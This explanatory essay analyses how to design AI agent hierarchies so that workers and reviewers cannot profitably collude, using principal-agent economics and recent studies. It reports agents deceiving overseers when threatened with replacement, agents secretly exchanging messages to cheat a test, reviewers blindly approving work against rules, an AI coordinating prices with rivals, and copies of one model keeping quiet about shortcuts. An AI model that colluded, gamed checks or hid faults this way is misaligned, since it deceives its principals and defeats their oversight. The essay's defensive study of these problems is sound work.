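# Designing hierarchies of AI agents so that collusion does not pay

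## AI agents in a hierarchy, and what counts as collusion

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with tools such as a web browser or a command line, that works on a task over many steps. Companies now run such agents in groups. An *orchestrator* divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *Workers* do the parts, and *reviewers* check the workers. The *principal* is the person or organisation that wants the work and oversees it. The principal relies mostly on what the agents report, so it faces the same problem that firms and governments have long had in keeping checkers from colluding with the parties they check. Economists, auditors and computer security engineers have all worked on versions of this problem, and their answers differ, partly because they have different kinds of collusion in mind.

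### Why principals delegate, and what they stop seeing

A language model works from a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay on software practice, distinguishes two problems that irrelevant material causes there. The model has to carry that material into every later decision, and the relevant facts become harder to pick out, even when the window has plenty of room left. An orchestrator therefore does better if another agent reads material such as log files.

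Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code gives other reasons: a worker can have fewer tools than the orchestrator, routine jobs can go to cheaper models, and several investigations can run at once. A Claude Code worker normally starts with only a message describing the task, without the earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator has read, and sends back a summary when it finishes. *Subagents*, from the database company ClickHouse, describes the same arrangement in the company's own product, where the parent agent gets the final answer and none of the steps. Workers in Claude Code can also start their own workers, by default up to three layers down, so the person at the top may be reading a summary of summaries. One suggested use is a reviewer that sends out a separate verifier for each fault it finds.

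A principal could see much of this. Claude Code keeps each worker's transcript, including tool calls and their results, for 30 days by default. But reading every transcript in full would use up the time that delegation saved, so in practice the principal reads a sample or asks another agent to check.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) bases its argument on the difficulty of observing everything a worker does. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another, knows things the other does not, and has different aims. Workers receive inputs and produce intermediate results that nobody else automatically sees. To observe them fully, an overseer would have to see and process every tool call, retrieved document and line of reasoning, so some relevant information stays with the worker. The written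 reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and the model's weights are not readable in any useful way. An overseer that is itself a language model can get through more text than a person would, but its context window is finite, and models lose track of facts in long texts.

Private information does no harm when everyone wants the same thing. As evidence that agents' aims can differ from their overseers', Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived their overseers when threatened with replacement or given a conflicting goal. The resulting gap between what the principal wanted and what it got is *agency loss*. It comes through hidden action, when a worker cuts corners unobserved, or hidden information, when a model conceals what kind of agent it is until it has won trust.

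A gold mine illustrates the hidden-action case. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works. At a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for the larger find, gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433, without the owner having to observe effort.

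Language models may not be the calculating agents that such examples assume. Training a model towards an objective does not guarantee that it will respond to a bonus as a miner would, so whether a given incentive moves a given model has to be tested by experiment. Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption is, if anything, more natural for these models than for people, because developers train them to optimise objectives, but that inference seems hasty. They respond more convincingly to a different objection, that better technology will let overseers see everything. If complete observation were easy, they argue, there would be little reason to delegate.

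This framing leaves out a third level, though. The gold mine has an owner and a miner, and in the systems that Rauba and colleagues define, the supervising agent is itself the principal. When the supervising agent answers to people, it too is an agent with private information. Better monitoring, a standard remedy for hidden action, then adds a monitor whose silence may benefit the worker. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this three-level arrangement in the 1980s.

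### A worker, a reviewer and a software change

Suppose a company's payment service sometimes charges a customer twice. A worker writes a change to fix this, and a reviewer tests it. An orchestrator reads the review and decides whether to merge the change into the live program. The principal receives a report that the fault is gone and all tests pass. Later, the principal sees some of the consequences, such as a customer complaint, though it may see nothing for months.

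The proper repair is long, and the worker finds a shortcut that handles only the cases the tests cover. If nobody reports the shortcut, the worker gains something, such as a higher score in training, credit for finishing under budget, a larger share of later tasks, or progress towards some aim it picked up in training. What counts as a gain depends on how its developers built and trained it. The worker loses this gain if the reviewer reports the shortcut, so the reviewer's silence is valuable to it. The two may therefore reach a *side contract*, a hidden agreement about what to report and what each gives the other. Their joint gain from deceiving the principal is the *stake*. The orchestrator can join in by merging a change it knows is bad or by leaving an awkward finding out of the report.

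Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested a similar setup. Boards of language model agents decided whether to merge a code change that hid a flaw, such as a missing access check or a password written into the code. Some members received a private instruction to get it approved, along with a cover story that sounded like a reasonable engineering trade-off. In 316 of 504 attempts, every colluder voted to approve. Because the experimenters ordered the collusion, this figure is weak evidence of how often agents would collude unasked. Agents can also collude without being told to. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and organised joint cheating on a test, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

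### Coordination, benefit and harm

*Collusion* is coordination between two or more agents that benefits them and harms the principal. Researchers disagree about nearly every part of this definition.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, define collusion by benefit and harm. Formally, a group colludes relative to a baseline if every member is better off than under it and every victim is worse off. They leave out secrecy and intention because, they argue, the damage is the same without them. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that "better off" assumes each agent has a utility function, and that language models may not have a coherent one. They count an act as collusive if the agents communicated and the system's operator regards the act as harmful.

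Leaving benefit out of the definition makes sense for a detector, which has to work from what it can observe. Benefit is harder to leave out when designing rewards and penalties, because incentives work only on agents that favour some outcomes over others. For this purpose, it is enough to say that colluders benefit if their agreement brings about more of whatever their behaviour reliably steers towards.

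Harm is the easiest part to measure. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a group of agents a shared task with a numerical objective and compute how far the result falls below what the same system achieves without collusion. They also read the agents' messages and find that agents often plan in writing to collude but then choose actions that do no damage, which they call "collusion on paper". A principal that looked only at messages would therefore raise alarms over plans that did no harm.

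Coordination is harder to identify, because an agent can be invited to collude and refuse. Current detectors do not reliably distinguish agents that refuse from those that agree. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector that analyzes a model's internal activity, it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of agents that had received the same invitation and refused it.

Several things look like collusion but lack one of its parts, and the most common is honest private coordination. For example, the reviewer may privately ask the worker which input triggered the double charge, which benefits the principal. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee experiments, where a group chooses between a fair option and a bad one, agents with a private channel and an honest purpose unanimously backed the bad option in 2% of episodes, compared with 41% for colluding agents. A ban on private communication would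 have stopped the honest coordination as well as the collusion.

The worker may also deceive the reviewer instead of colluding with it, and this can do as much harm. In the same experiments, deceivers told to act without partners voted for the bad option in 43% of episodes. But the remedy for deception is nearly the opposite of the remedy for collusion. More information and better tools will help a deceived reviewer, because it is on the principal's side, whereas a colluding reviewer that learns more has more to trade with the worker.

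If both agents misread the specification, they make the same mistake without agreeing to anything, and threatening to punish them does not correct the misreading.

Price-fixing between rival sellers' agents meets a general definition of collusion, but it enriches the sellers at their customers' expense. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated vending business, run by the testing firm Andon Labs, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to competing agents and later reported that its coordination had worked. Collusion inside a hierarchy instead harms the party the agents work for. That party chooses who reviews whom, what each agent knows and what each one earns, so it has far more control over the agents than a competition authority has over a market.

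### Two hard cases

Suppose the reviewer and the worker run on the same model, and the reviewer approves the bad change because neither has thought of the customer who presses the button twice. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and shared training is such a cause. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion more broadly, as an agent failing at its assigned role because of its interaction with others. This would include a reviewer that judges a text leniently because the style resembles its own.

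Under the three-part definition, the blind spot is a shared mistake rather than collusion, because the reviewer cannot report a fault it does not see. In principle, raising the reward for finding faults can distinguish the two cases. A reviewer that was keeping quiet for gain should start reporting once the reward is high enough, while one that cannot see the fault will go on approving the work. The remedy for a blind spot is to use a reviewer with different weaknesses.

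Now suppose the reviewer does see the shortcut. It and the worker have never exchanged messages, but neither mentions the shortcut and both benefit. Rose and colleagues would call this collusion only if some communication took place, though they count indirect forms, including observing another agent's past actions. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) also counts tacit coordination as collusion, and such coordination can emerge from shared incentives without any direct message.

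The broader view of collusion is the better one here, provided that each agent's silence depends on what it expects of the other. If the reviewer keeps quiet because it expects the worker to keep quiet about the reviewer's own lapses, the two are coordinating, and the principal will not stop them by cutting every channel between them. If the reviewer would have kept quiet whoever the worker was, because reporting is tedious, the two agents have failed separately, without any agreement. Similar agents, and especially copies of one model, can coordinate through expectations more easily. Hammond and colleagues describe how such an agent might reason that its counterpart will probably choose as it does, so if it cooperates, the other will too.

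### How an agreement can fail

An arrangement is *collusion-proof* when no group of agents gains from a side contract. Any side contract the agents might want must be worthless, impossible to reach, unenforceable or likely to be exposed, but the agents themselves need not be honest.

The worker and the reviewer cannot both gain from hiding a fault if the principal rewards the reviewer for proving it by at least as much as the worker could offer for silence. That reward may have to be large. The principal can also reduce what the worker gains from the reviewer's silence, for instance by giving the worker no credit until the change has run for a month without trouble.

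Agents cannot reach a collusive deal if they cannot find each other, communicate, or agree on terms. Isolating them can create the first two conditions. The third rests on a classic result about bargaining, which Hammond and colleagues summarise. When a buyer and a seller are each unsure what the deal is worth to the other, no procedure can guarantee that they will trade whenever both would gain. A reviewer selling its silence may therefore ask too much and lose the sale if it does not know how much the worker stands to gain. A principal can create this uncertainty by keeping the agents' incentives secret from one another.

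A collusive agreement is likely to collapse if nothing enforces it, and no court will hold a worker to its promise of a favour next week. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions under which human cartels last, including repeated dealings within a small circle, members who can observe one another, and a credible way to punish cheats. Sealed bids remove some of these conditions, because a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice. In the software example, the equivalent is a reviewer that meets each worker once and whose verdicts the worker never learns.

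The risk of exposure can make collusion unprofitable. Let *S* be the colluders' joint gain if they are not discovered, *L* their joint loss if they are, and *q* the probability of discovery. The expected value of colluding is (1 − *q*)*S* − *qL*, which is negative only when *q* exceeds *S*/(*S* + *L*). Discovery therefore has to be more likely than not if the possible loss equals the possible gain, but a chance of just over one in ten is enough if the loss is nine times the gain. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so there may be no lasting agent to penalise. If *L* is zero as a result, colluding has a positive expected value unless discovery is certain.

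The principal can raise *q* by using auditors and independent tests, or by rewarding the first colluder to confess. Members of the European truck cartel received fines totalling 2.93 billion euros in 2016, but the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel.

These designs can interfere with each other. Openness helps outsiders catch a false report, but it also helps colluders check that their partners have kept to the deal. For that reason, the European Commission once made container shipping lines stop announcing their intended price rises. If a principal publishes every review to all its agents, a third agent can more easily notice that the payment fix is bad, but the worker can also see that the reviewer kept quiet as agreed.

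## What it costs to pay a reviewer for honesty

The most direct way to keep a reviewer from selling its silence is to pay it more for speaking up. Most later economic work on collusion inside organisations builds on Tirole's three-level model, published in 1986, in which preventing collusion costs the principal in two ways. The principal rewards the reviewer for damaging evidence, and it asks less of the worker than it otherwise would, because a worker with less to hide can offer less for silence.

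### Productivity, evidence and the worker's rent

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) gives a compact version of the model. A worker produces revenue of θ + *a* for the principal, where *a* is the worker's effort and θ is its productivity, which is either low or high and outside its control. The worker learns θ before deciding how hard to work. The principal sees only the total revenue, so it cannot tell whether the worker was productive but made little effort or was less productive but worked hard. Effort costs the worker *v*(*a*), and each extra unit costs more than the last.

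Suppose the payment service already has a routine that recognises repeated requests, so the double-charging fault is easy to repair, and only the worker has read that part of the code. If the worker doesn't mention the routine, it can deliver what the principal expects from a hard repair with little effort.

Let *d* be the gap between high and low productivity. When productivity is low, the principal asks for effort *a* and pays a wage of *v*(*a*), which just covers the worker's cost. A worker with high productivity can deliver the same revenue with effort of only *a* − *d*. By pretending that productivity is low, it collects *v*(*a*), spends *v*(*a* − *d*) and keeps the difference:

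*v*(*a*) − *v*(*a* − *d*)

The worker will admit to high productivity only if the principal leaves it at least this much for doing so. Economists call this amount an *information rent*, the extra pay an agent gets because it knows something the principal does not.

Take *v*(*a*) = *a*²/2 and *d* = 0.5. Extra effort is worth its cost up to *a* = 1, the level a fully informed principal would ask for. The rent is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 at *a* = 1 and 0.32 − 0.045 = 0.275 at *a* = 0.8.

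The principal can add a reviewer, which cannot see effort but sometimes finds proof of θ. Tirole assumed that this proof is *hard information*, which the reviewer can hide but cannot forge. A failing test is an example, because the principal can run it. The statement "I found no problems" is *soft information*, because a reviewer can say it regardless of what it saw. Once the principal has proof of high productivity, it can demand full effort and pay no rent.

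If the reviewer and the worker do not collude, the principal can get honest reports for an ordinary fixed wage. The reviewer earns the same whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that preceded the published model, gives the example of a production engineer who samples a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty.

The fixed wage fails once the worker and reviewer can make hidden transfers. The worker loses its information rent if the evidence comes out, so it will pay the reviewer up to that amount to hide it, and a reviewer on a fixed wage gives up nothing by accepting. Tirole's engineer is an extreme case, since he can under-report faults at will and the principal never observes quality for itself. With hidden transfers, his reports are worthless whatever the principal pays him, so the principal does better not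 to hire him. Hard evidence makes the reviewer useful again because the principal can safely pay for it.

### Outbidding the worker and shrinking the stake

To get the evidence, the principal has to give the reviewer a reward at least as large as the stake each time it proves that productivity is high. In *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship*, Strausz (1996) calls this outbidding and distinguishes it from stake reduction, in which the principal makes the worker's pay depend less on the report. A principal will usually want some of both.

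Suppose productivity is high half the time and the reviewer finds proof in 60% of those cases, or 30% of all reviews. If the principal asks for *a* = 1 when productivity is low, the expected reward is 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.1125. If it asks for *a* = 0.8 instead, the expected reward falls to 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.0825.

The lower target costs the principal a little when productivity really is low. Revenue falls by 0.2 and the wage by 0.18, a loss of 0.02 that occurs half the time, so the expected loss is 0.01. In exchange, the principal saves 0.05: 0.03 on the reviewer's reward and 0.02 on the rents it still pays when the reviewer finds nothing. The first cuts in effort cost the least because the last bit of effort was barely worth its cost.

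So collusion can do damage even when nobody colludes, because the principal keeps the stake small by weakening the worker's incentives. Tirole suspected that the same pressure explains why organisations drift towards impersonal rules and give supervisors less discretion than their knowledge would justify.

### Who carries the risk

The reward is a real cost only to the extent that the principal can't recover it when the reviewer finds nothing. If the reviewer can bear losses and is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average pay, the principal can charge it 0.0825 for each review and pay it 0.275 for each proof of high productivity. The reviewer then breaks even on average and gains nothing by taking a bribe of 0.275 or less, and the principal pays no more than it would pay an incorruptible reviewer. Mookherjee describes the limiting case, in which the principal in effect sells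 the firm to the reviewer, which then has no reason to hide its findings because it is the owner.

Few reviewers fit that description. A risk-averse reviewer dislikes pay that depends on the luck of finding evidence, so the principal has to pay it a premium for bearing that risk. For small stakes, the premium grows roughly with the square of the stake, so cutting the stake from 0.375 to 0.275 cuts the premium by nearly half. This gives the principal another reason to ask less of the worker.

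Limited liability, a bound on how much an agent can lose, changes the result more sharply. If the reviewer cannot pay the 0.0825 charge, it keeps the rewards. Compared with knowing θ itself, the principal then loses an average of 0.25(1 − *a*)² in production by asking for less than full effort. It also expects to pay the stake times *m*, where *m* is the probability that it pays the stake to somebody. Minimising the total loss gives *a* = 1 − *m*.

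| Arrangement | *m* | Best effort target | Stake | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Incorruptible reviewer on a fixed wage | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.065 |
| Corruptible, risk-neutral, able to bear losses | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.065 |
| Corruptible, limited liability, bribes arrive in full | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Corruptible, limited liability, half of each bribe lost | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.101 |

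With limited liability and frictionless bribes, the reviewer is worth nothing to the principal. When productivity is high, the principal pays the stake either way, to the reviewer if there is proof and to the worker if there is none. If the principal kept the target at 0.8 and paid the expected reward of 0.0825 on top, its loss would be 0.1475, which is worse than having no reviewer. The reviewer is worth having only if part of each bribe is lost in transfer. If half is lost, the principal can outbid the worker with half the stake.

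This example is harsher than Tirole's model in one respect, because his reviewer can also prove that productivity is low, which neither party wants to hide. With that proof, the principal can ask for full effort on a hard job without giving anyone a reason to pretend that a job is hard. Mookherjee calls this an advocacy role, and it makes a costless reviewer worth having even if the reviewer will bear no risk.

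For an AI reviewer, limited liability seems the more relevant obstacle, since an agent that its developer can restart may have nothing lasting to lose. But a training score can go below zero, so a developer could deduct points for every review that reports no faults and add points for every proven fault, provided that the score influences the agent as pay influences a person.

### Why the principal can usually ignore contracts that allow collusion

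Tirole showed that in his model the principal gains nothing by allowing a little collusion rather than ruling it out altogether.

Suppose that under some contract the pair hides proof of high productivity. The principal pays out a rent of 0.275, of which the worker passes 0.2 to the reviewer and keeps 0.075. The principal could instead write a contract that, if the proof is disclosed, pays the reviewer 0.2 and the worker 0.075 above the cost of its effort. Both would then be as well off as they were with the bribe, so they would gain nothing by hiding the proof. The principal would learn the truth and pay no more than before. Any contract that leads to collusion can therefore be replaced by one that prevents it at no greater cost. Strausz proves a version in which part of each bribe is lost. In that version the principal does strictly better, because paying the reviewer directly avoids the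 loss.

The argument resembles the revelation principle, the result that a principal can usually consider only arrangements in which agents report truthfully. It also demands a lot of the principal, which has to know what deal the pair would strike, block it without opening the way to another, and keep its own promises.

### Deals without a court, forged evidence and skipped reviews

Tirole assumed that side contracts bind the parties. Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis (2017), in *Relational incentive contracts with collusion*, study deals that rest only on a continuing relationship. In the example above, suppose the reviewer keeps quiet first, the worker then owes it half the stake, and a worker that defaults gets no more favours. An opportunity to collude arises in 30% of tasks. Defaulting saves the worker 0.1375 now, while paying preserves an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.1375 on each future task.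 The worker therefore pays only if, after each task, it expects at least a 77% chance of meeting the same reviewer again.

Assuming that side contracts are binding is thus pessimistic. A principal that pays enough to outbid a binding deal also outbids one the parties might break, though it may pay more than it needs to. Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis also report that when a principal has trouble keeping its promises of bonuses, it can benefit from delegating to a supervisor who takes kickbacks, presumably because that supervisor has a personal interest in seeing the bonuses paid.

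The assumption that nobody can forge evidence matters more. In software, a reviewer working alone cannot invent a failing test for correct code, but the worker can plant a fault for the reviewer to find, and the two can share the reward. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, analyse evidence of this kind, which a supervisor can forge only with the worker's help. Their example is a blood sample after a car accident, which a police officer can easily swap for a clean one if the driver cooperates.

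If the worker and reviewer can together produce any report they like, they will choose the one with the largest combined payment. The principal can prevent this only by keeping their combined payment the same for every report. It can still shift money between them, so that a bad report lowers the worker's pay by exactly as much as it raises the reviewer's.

Tirole's model also places the deal after the review, when both parties know what the reviewer found. They could agree beforehand that the reviewer will not look. Suppose a review costs the reviewer 0.03, and a worker that knows its productivity is high makes an offer before the review starts. If the review goes ahead, the worker expects to lose 0.6 × 0.275 = 0.165, and the reviewer expects to earn the same amount in rewards, minus the cost of the review. Skipping the review saves the pair that cost, so a reward equal to the stake no longer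 prevents the deal. The reward has to rise by 0.03/0.6 = 0.05, to 0.325.

The increase is small when reviews cost little and usually turn up evidence. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), who added agreements of this sort to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* and found that the principal can ignore them under those conditions. Otherwise, the principal must widen the gap between the reviewer's pay for evidence and its pay for an empty report. A gap of 0.325 also deters agreements made after the review, which require a gap of only 0.275. This is consistent with the working-paper version, in which Bac and Küçükşenel (2005) find that the principal can ignore one type of agreement or the other, depending on the parameters.

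Collusion agreed before the review seems more natural for AI reviewers, since a reviewer can keep its side of the agreement just by testing lightly. Anyone reading the logs of its tool calls can see whether it ran any tests, but will find it much harder to tell whether it avoided the ones most likely to fail.

### When tolerating collusion is cheaper

Economists have found several situations in which the principal does better by allowing some collusion. In each, one of the conditions behind Tirole's argument fails.

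The principal may not know whether its reviewer is corruptible. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a mix of honest and dishonest auditors. A reward for refusing bribes must also go to the honest ones, who would have refused anyway. With an effort target of 0.8 and bribes that reach the reviewer in full, deterring collusion costs 0.0825 per review. If one reviewer in ten would collude, tolerating collusion costs a tenth as much, 0.00825, because the principal overpays only when a dishonest reviewer has proof. If part of each bribe is lost, deterring collusion is cheaper than tolerating it only when the share of dishonest reviewers exceeds the share of the bribe that reaches the reviewer.

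That calculation needs care when all the reviewers are copies of one model. "One in ten" then describes the principal's uncertainty about the whole group, so a principal that takes the gamble may end up tolerating collusion in every review.

The principal may also be unable to stick to its contract. In Strausz's model, a worker can carry out a project whose cost is either low or high, and the reviewer knows which. Afterwards, there is an imperfect signal of whether the two colluded. Suppose the project is worth 10 to the principal and costs 4 or 8 with equal probability. Suppose also that the recipient of a bribe gets 90% of it, and that the signal indicates collusion in 90% of cases with collusion and 10% of cases without.

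If the principal can commit itself, it pays 8 only when the reviewer reports a high cost and no alarm follows, and otherwise offers 4. A low-cost worker that colludes then collects the extra 4 only one time in ten, so a reward of 0.36 to the reviewer is enough to outbid the worker. The principal's expected profit is 3.72.

A problem arises when the reviewer honestly reports a high cost but a false alarm goes off. The contract then requires the principal to offer 4, the worker declines, and a worthwhile project is lost. But because the contract prevents collusion, the principal knows the alarm is false and wants to raise the offer to 8. Everyone foresees this, so the alarm no longer deters collusion. If the principal cannot resist renegotiating, preventing collusion takes a reward of 3.6 for every report of low cost, which cuts expected profit to 2.2. The principal would expect to earn 3 by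 doing without a reviewer and offering 4 to everyone, and 3.7 by letting the reviewer and worker collude, ignoring the report and relying on the alarm. In that last case an alarm does indicate a low-cost worker, so the principal does not want to raise the offer.

Khalil and colleagues argue for tolerating collusion because preventing it can lead to extortion. In their model, the reviewer investigates poor results and finds proof that the worker worked, proof that it shirked, or nothing. Suppose the worker earns 10 for proof that it worked. When the reviewer finds nothing, the two can forge that proof and share the 10. To prevent this, the principal could pay the reviewer 10 for admitting that it found nothing. But then a reviewer that has found proof of work could also earn 10 by hiding it, so it can demand money from the worker to report it.

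The principal can deter both bribery and extortion by paying the worker the same for an inconclusive review as for proof of work, but this gives shirkers a good chance of full pay. Khalil and colleagues show that the principal does better to allow the bribe. If the worker and reviewer split the 10 equally, a worker with an inconclusive review ends up with 5, so the bribe acts as a fine and real proof of work is still worth more to the worker. They would never allow extortion, because it penalizes workers that did what the principal wanted. Tolerating bribes also has no advantage if the worker has all the bargaining power, since the reviewer then gets nothing and there is no fine.

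Tolerating some collusion can also help the principal when reviewers make mistakes. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, study a supervisor of two workers that either sees their efforts correctly or draws one of the four possible findings at random. If the supervisor sees correctly 60% of the time, it is wrong in 30% of reviews, because a quarter of the random findings are right by chance. Honest reporting can therefore punish workers who did their job. Under a contract that gives both workers reason to work, a finding that both shirked is almost certainly an error, and some collusion helps correct it in their favour. Allowing this collusion benefits the principal when the supervisor's accuracy is intermediate. The principal should prevent collusion if the supervisor is very accurate, and should not use a supervisor at all if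 it is very inaccurate. The benefit disappears with a single worker.

In all of these models, the harm from collusion is an overpaid wage or some lost effort, and the principal knows roughly how large it is. The results apply to AI agents doing similar work, such as routine changes whose worst outcome is a little wasted budget. They are much less useful when a reviewer might be hiding a security hole, because the possible loss then has no obvious limit.

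### Pricing a failing test

The double-charging fault shows how the reviewer's reward has to fit the rest of the contract. Suppose the worker earns 10 points when the principal accepts its change. The proper repair takes effort worth 6 points, and the shortcut takes effort worth 1. The reviewer earns a reward for any test that makes the change fail.

In ordinary practice, the failing change would go back to the worker, who would do the proper repair and still collect its 10 points. The worker then loses 6 points by being exposed, so the reviewer's reward must be at least 6. But a worker that has already done the proper repair can plant a trivial fault, let the reviewer find it, and remove it for 0.5 points. The reward must be at most 0.5 to make this unprofitable, so no reward meets both conditions. Fining the worker for failed tests does not help, because a fine raises the value of the reviewer's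 silence and the worker's loss from planting a fault by the same amount.

The conflict goes away if a failed change ends the worker's part in the job. The worker forfeits its 10 points, another agent does the repair, and the reviewer earns the 10 points the worker lost. The pair receives 10 in total whether the test fails or not, so it gains nothing by hiding a real fault or planting a false one. If any favour between them loses a tenth of its value, any reviewer reward between 9 and about 11 works. The worker prefers the proper repair as long as the reviewer catches at least half of all shortcuts.

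The principal pays the reviewer 10 for a change it cannot use, then pays again for the repair. A worker that made an honest mistake also loses as much as one that took a shortcut on purpose. The principal can soften this penalty by basing less of the worker's pay on the review, which also allows a smaller reward for the reviewer, but shortcuts then become more tempting.

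## How AI agents could collude without bribes

In Tirole's model, the reviewer hides evidence because the worker pays it to. AI agents can rarely pay such a bribe, since most hold no money and a worker can't hand over the points it earned in training. But agents can gain from each other's silence in other ways, and a principal may find it harder to offer a reward for reporting that exceeds some of those gains.

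### What could take the place of money

Two agents that review each other's work can collude by trading approvals, since neither gives anything up by approving. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studies a game of this kind devised by Shi and colleagues. In each of ten episodes, two copies of a model each complete a task, exchange messages, and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete work log. But the logs are usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long and the agents can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything.

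The feedback, however, rewards accepting work blindly. Both agents earn 10 points whenever a verdict matches the truth, and the model does about 87% of its tasks correctly, so accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting blindly earns 1.3. No pair accepted blindly in the first episode, but over all ten episodes, both agents did so 65% of the time. Shi and colleagues had seen the same drift in 93.6% of runs across ten models. The agents usually first justified this in private notes that they carried from one episode to the next. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first broke it.

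Nobody told these agents to collude, which makes the result more relevant to real hierarchies than most. But the agents seem to have failed separately, for the same reason, rather than traded favours. An agent gains 8.7 points from blind acceptance whatever its partner does. When Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary agent with one they had trained to obey the rule, the ordinary agent kept accepting its partner's work despite getting no approvals in return.

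The agents had a reason to accept without evidence because the principal graded verdicts on whether they turned out right. The principal can remove that reason by grading verdicts on the evidence behind them. Luo and colleagues trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict backed by the full log, 0 for rejecting without the log, and −1 for accepting without it. The share of episodes in which the agents jointly accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. When the log arrived, the trained agents accepted as often as before.

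Fining reviewers for approving bad work is less reliable. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 point for a right verdict, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses a further λ for accepting bad work. If the partner's work is correct with probability *p*, the reviewer gains by accepting it blindly unless λ is at least (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). That threshold is about 11 when *p* is 0.87 and 36 when *p* is 0.95, so the fine has to rise as workers improve. A reviewer in the payment-service example would have the same incentive to approve blindly if the company scored it on how often its approvals proved correct, because most changes are good.

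A real exchange of favours requires each agent to respond to what the other did before. For example, a reviewer overlooks a worker's shortcut because it expects the worker to do the same when their roles are reversed. The agents therefore need a good chance of meeting again and a memory of past interactions, which many agents lack between tasks.

The best-known evidence that AI agents can sustain such restraint comes from markets. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model ran rival sellers for 300 rounds without exchanging messages. Each unit cost $1 to supply. Competing sellers would charge about $1.47 and a monopolist $1.93. The copies charged $1.67 on average and earned 44% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, although they were told only to maximise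 profit.

High prices alone don't prove that either seller kept its price high because it expected the other to do the same. When the experimenters described the same problem in abstract symbols, the model set prices of $2.83 and earned less than competing sellers would have. Some of the apparent restraint may therefore be poor pricing.

Rewards in training can also take the place of a bribe. If a developer trains a whole team on whether the principal accepts its work, the reviewer gains directly from keeping quiet about flaws, so the worker does not need to offer it anything. Something like this seems to have happened among the OpenAI agents that organised joint cheating in July 2026. They used a package repository, a store of software components, as a message board while trying to make a scoring program pass tasks that nobody could solve. They all shared this goal, so none had to bribe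 another. According to Luo and colleagues, OpenAI's list of causes includes agents adopting goals from one another.

### The argument from copies

A shared goal could make payment unnecessary even where the principal has kept the agents' scores apart. The worry is greatest when the worker and the reviewer are copies, meaning that they run on the same model weights. Suppose training has left the model with an unintended aim, such as getting its own code into as many live systems as possible. The argument then has three premises:

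1. The copies share the aim, so the reviewer gains as much as the worker when a bad change goes through.
2. Each copy can expect the other to act as it would itself, so the worker can count on the reviewer's silence without asking for it.
3. Neither copy wants the reward for reporting, except so far as the reward would serve the same aim.

If all three hold, the copies don't need a side contract. The principal can't intercept a message, block a transfer or wait for one party to break its promise, because the scheme involves none of these. The principal also can't rely on outbidding the worker.

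The second premise matters most before the review. If the worker would lose nine times as much from being reported as it would gain from the shortcut, the shortcut is worth taking only if the worker is more than 90% sure the reviewer will stay silent. A worker that isn't a copy of the reviewer could be that confident only through an agreement or a long history with it, but a copy may be able to get there by considering what it would do as the reviewer.

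The argument's weakest step is inferring a shared aim from shared weights. If two copies each want a high score for themselves, they want different things, as two candidates for one job do. A developer can also reward the model for accepted changes when it acts as a worker and for proven faults when it acts as a reviewer.

Mohsin and Rahman show that extra training can give agents with a common base model sharply different aims. They trained one set of additional weights on the replies of agents that had colluded, and another on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly. All the agents then received the same honest instructions. In a pilot, agents trained on the colluders' replies voted for the bad option 96% of the time, while agents trained on the honest replies never did. A developer could use such training to give a reviewer different aims from a worker's. The result also shows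 that a group of agents can share a bad aim that appears in none of their prompts, although here the experimenters trained it into them.

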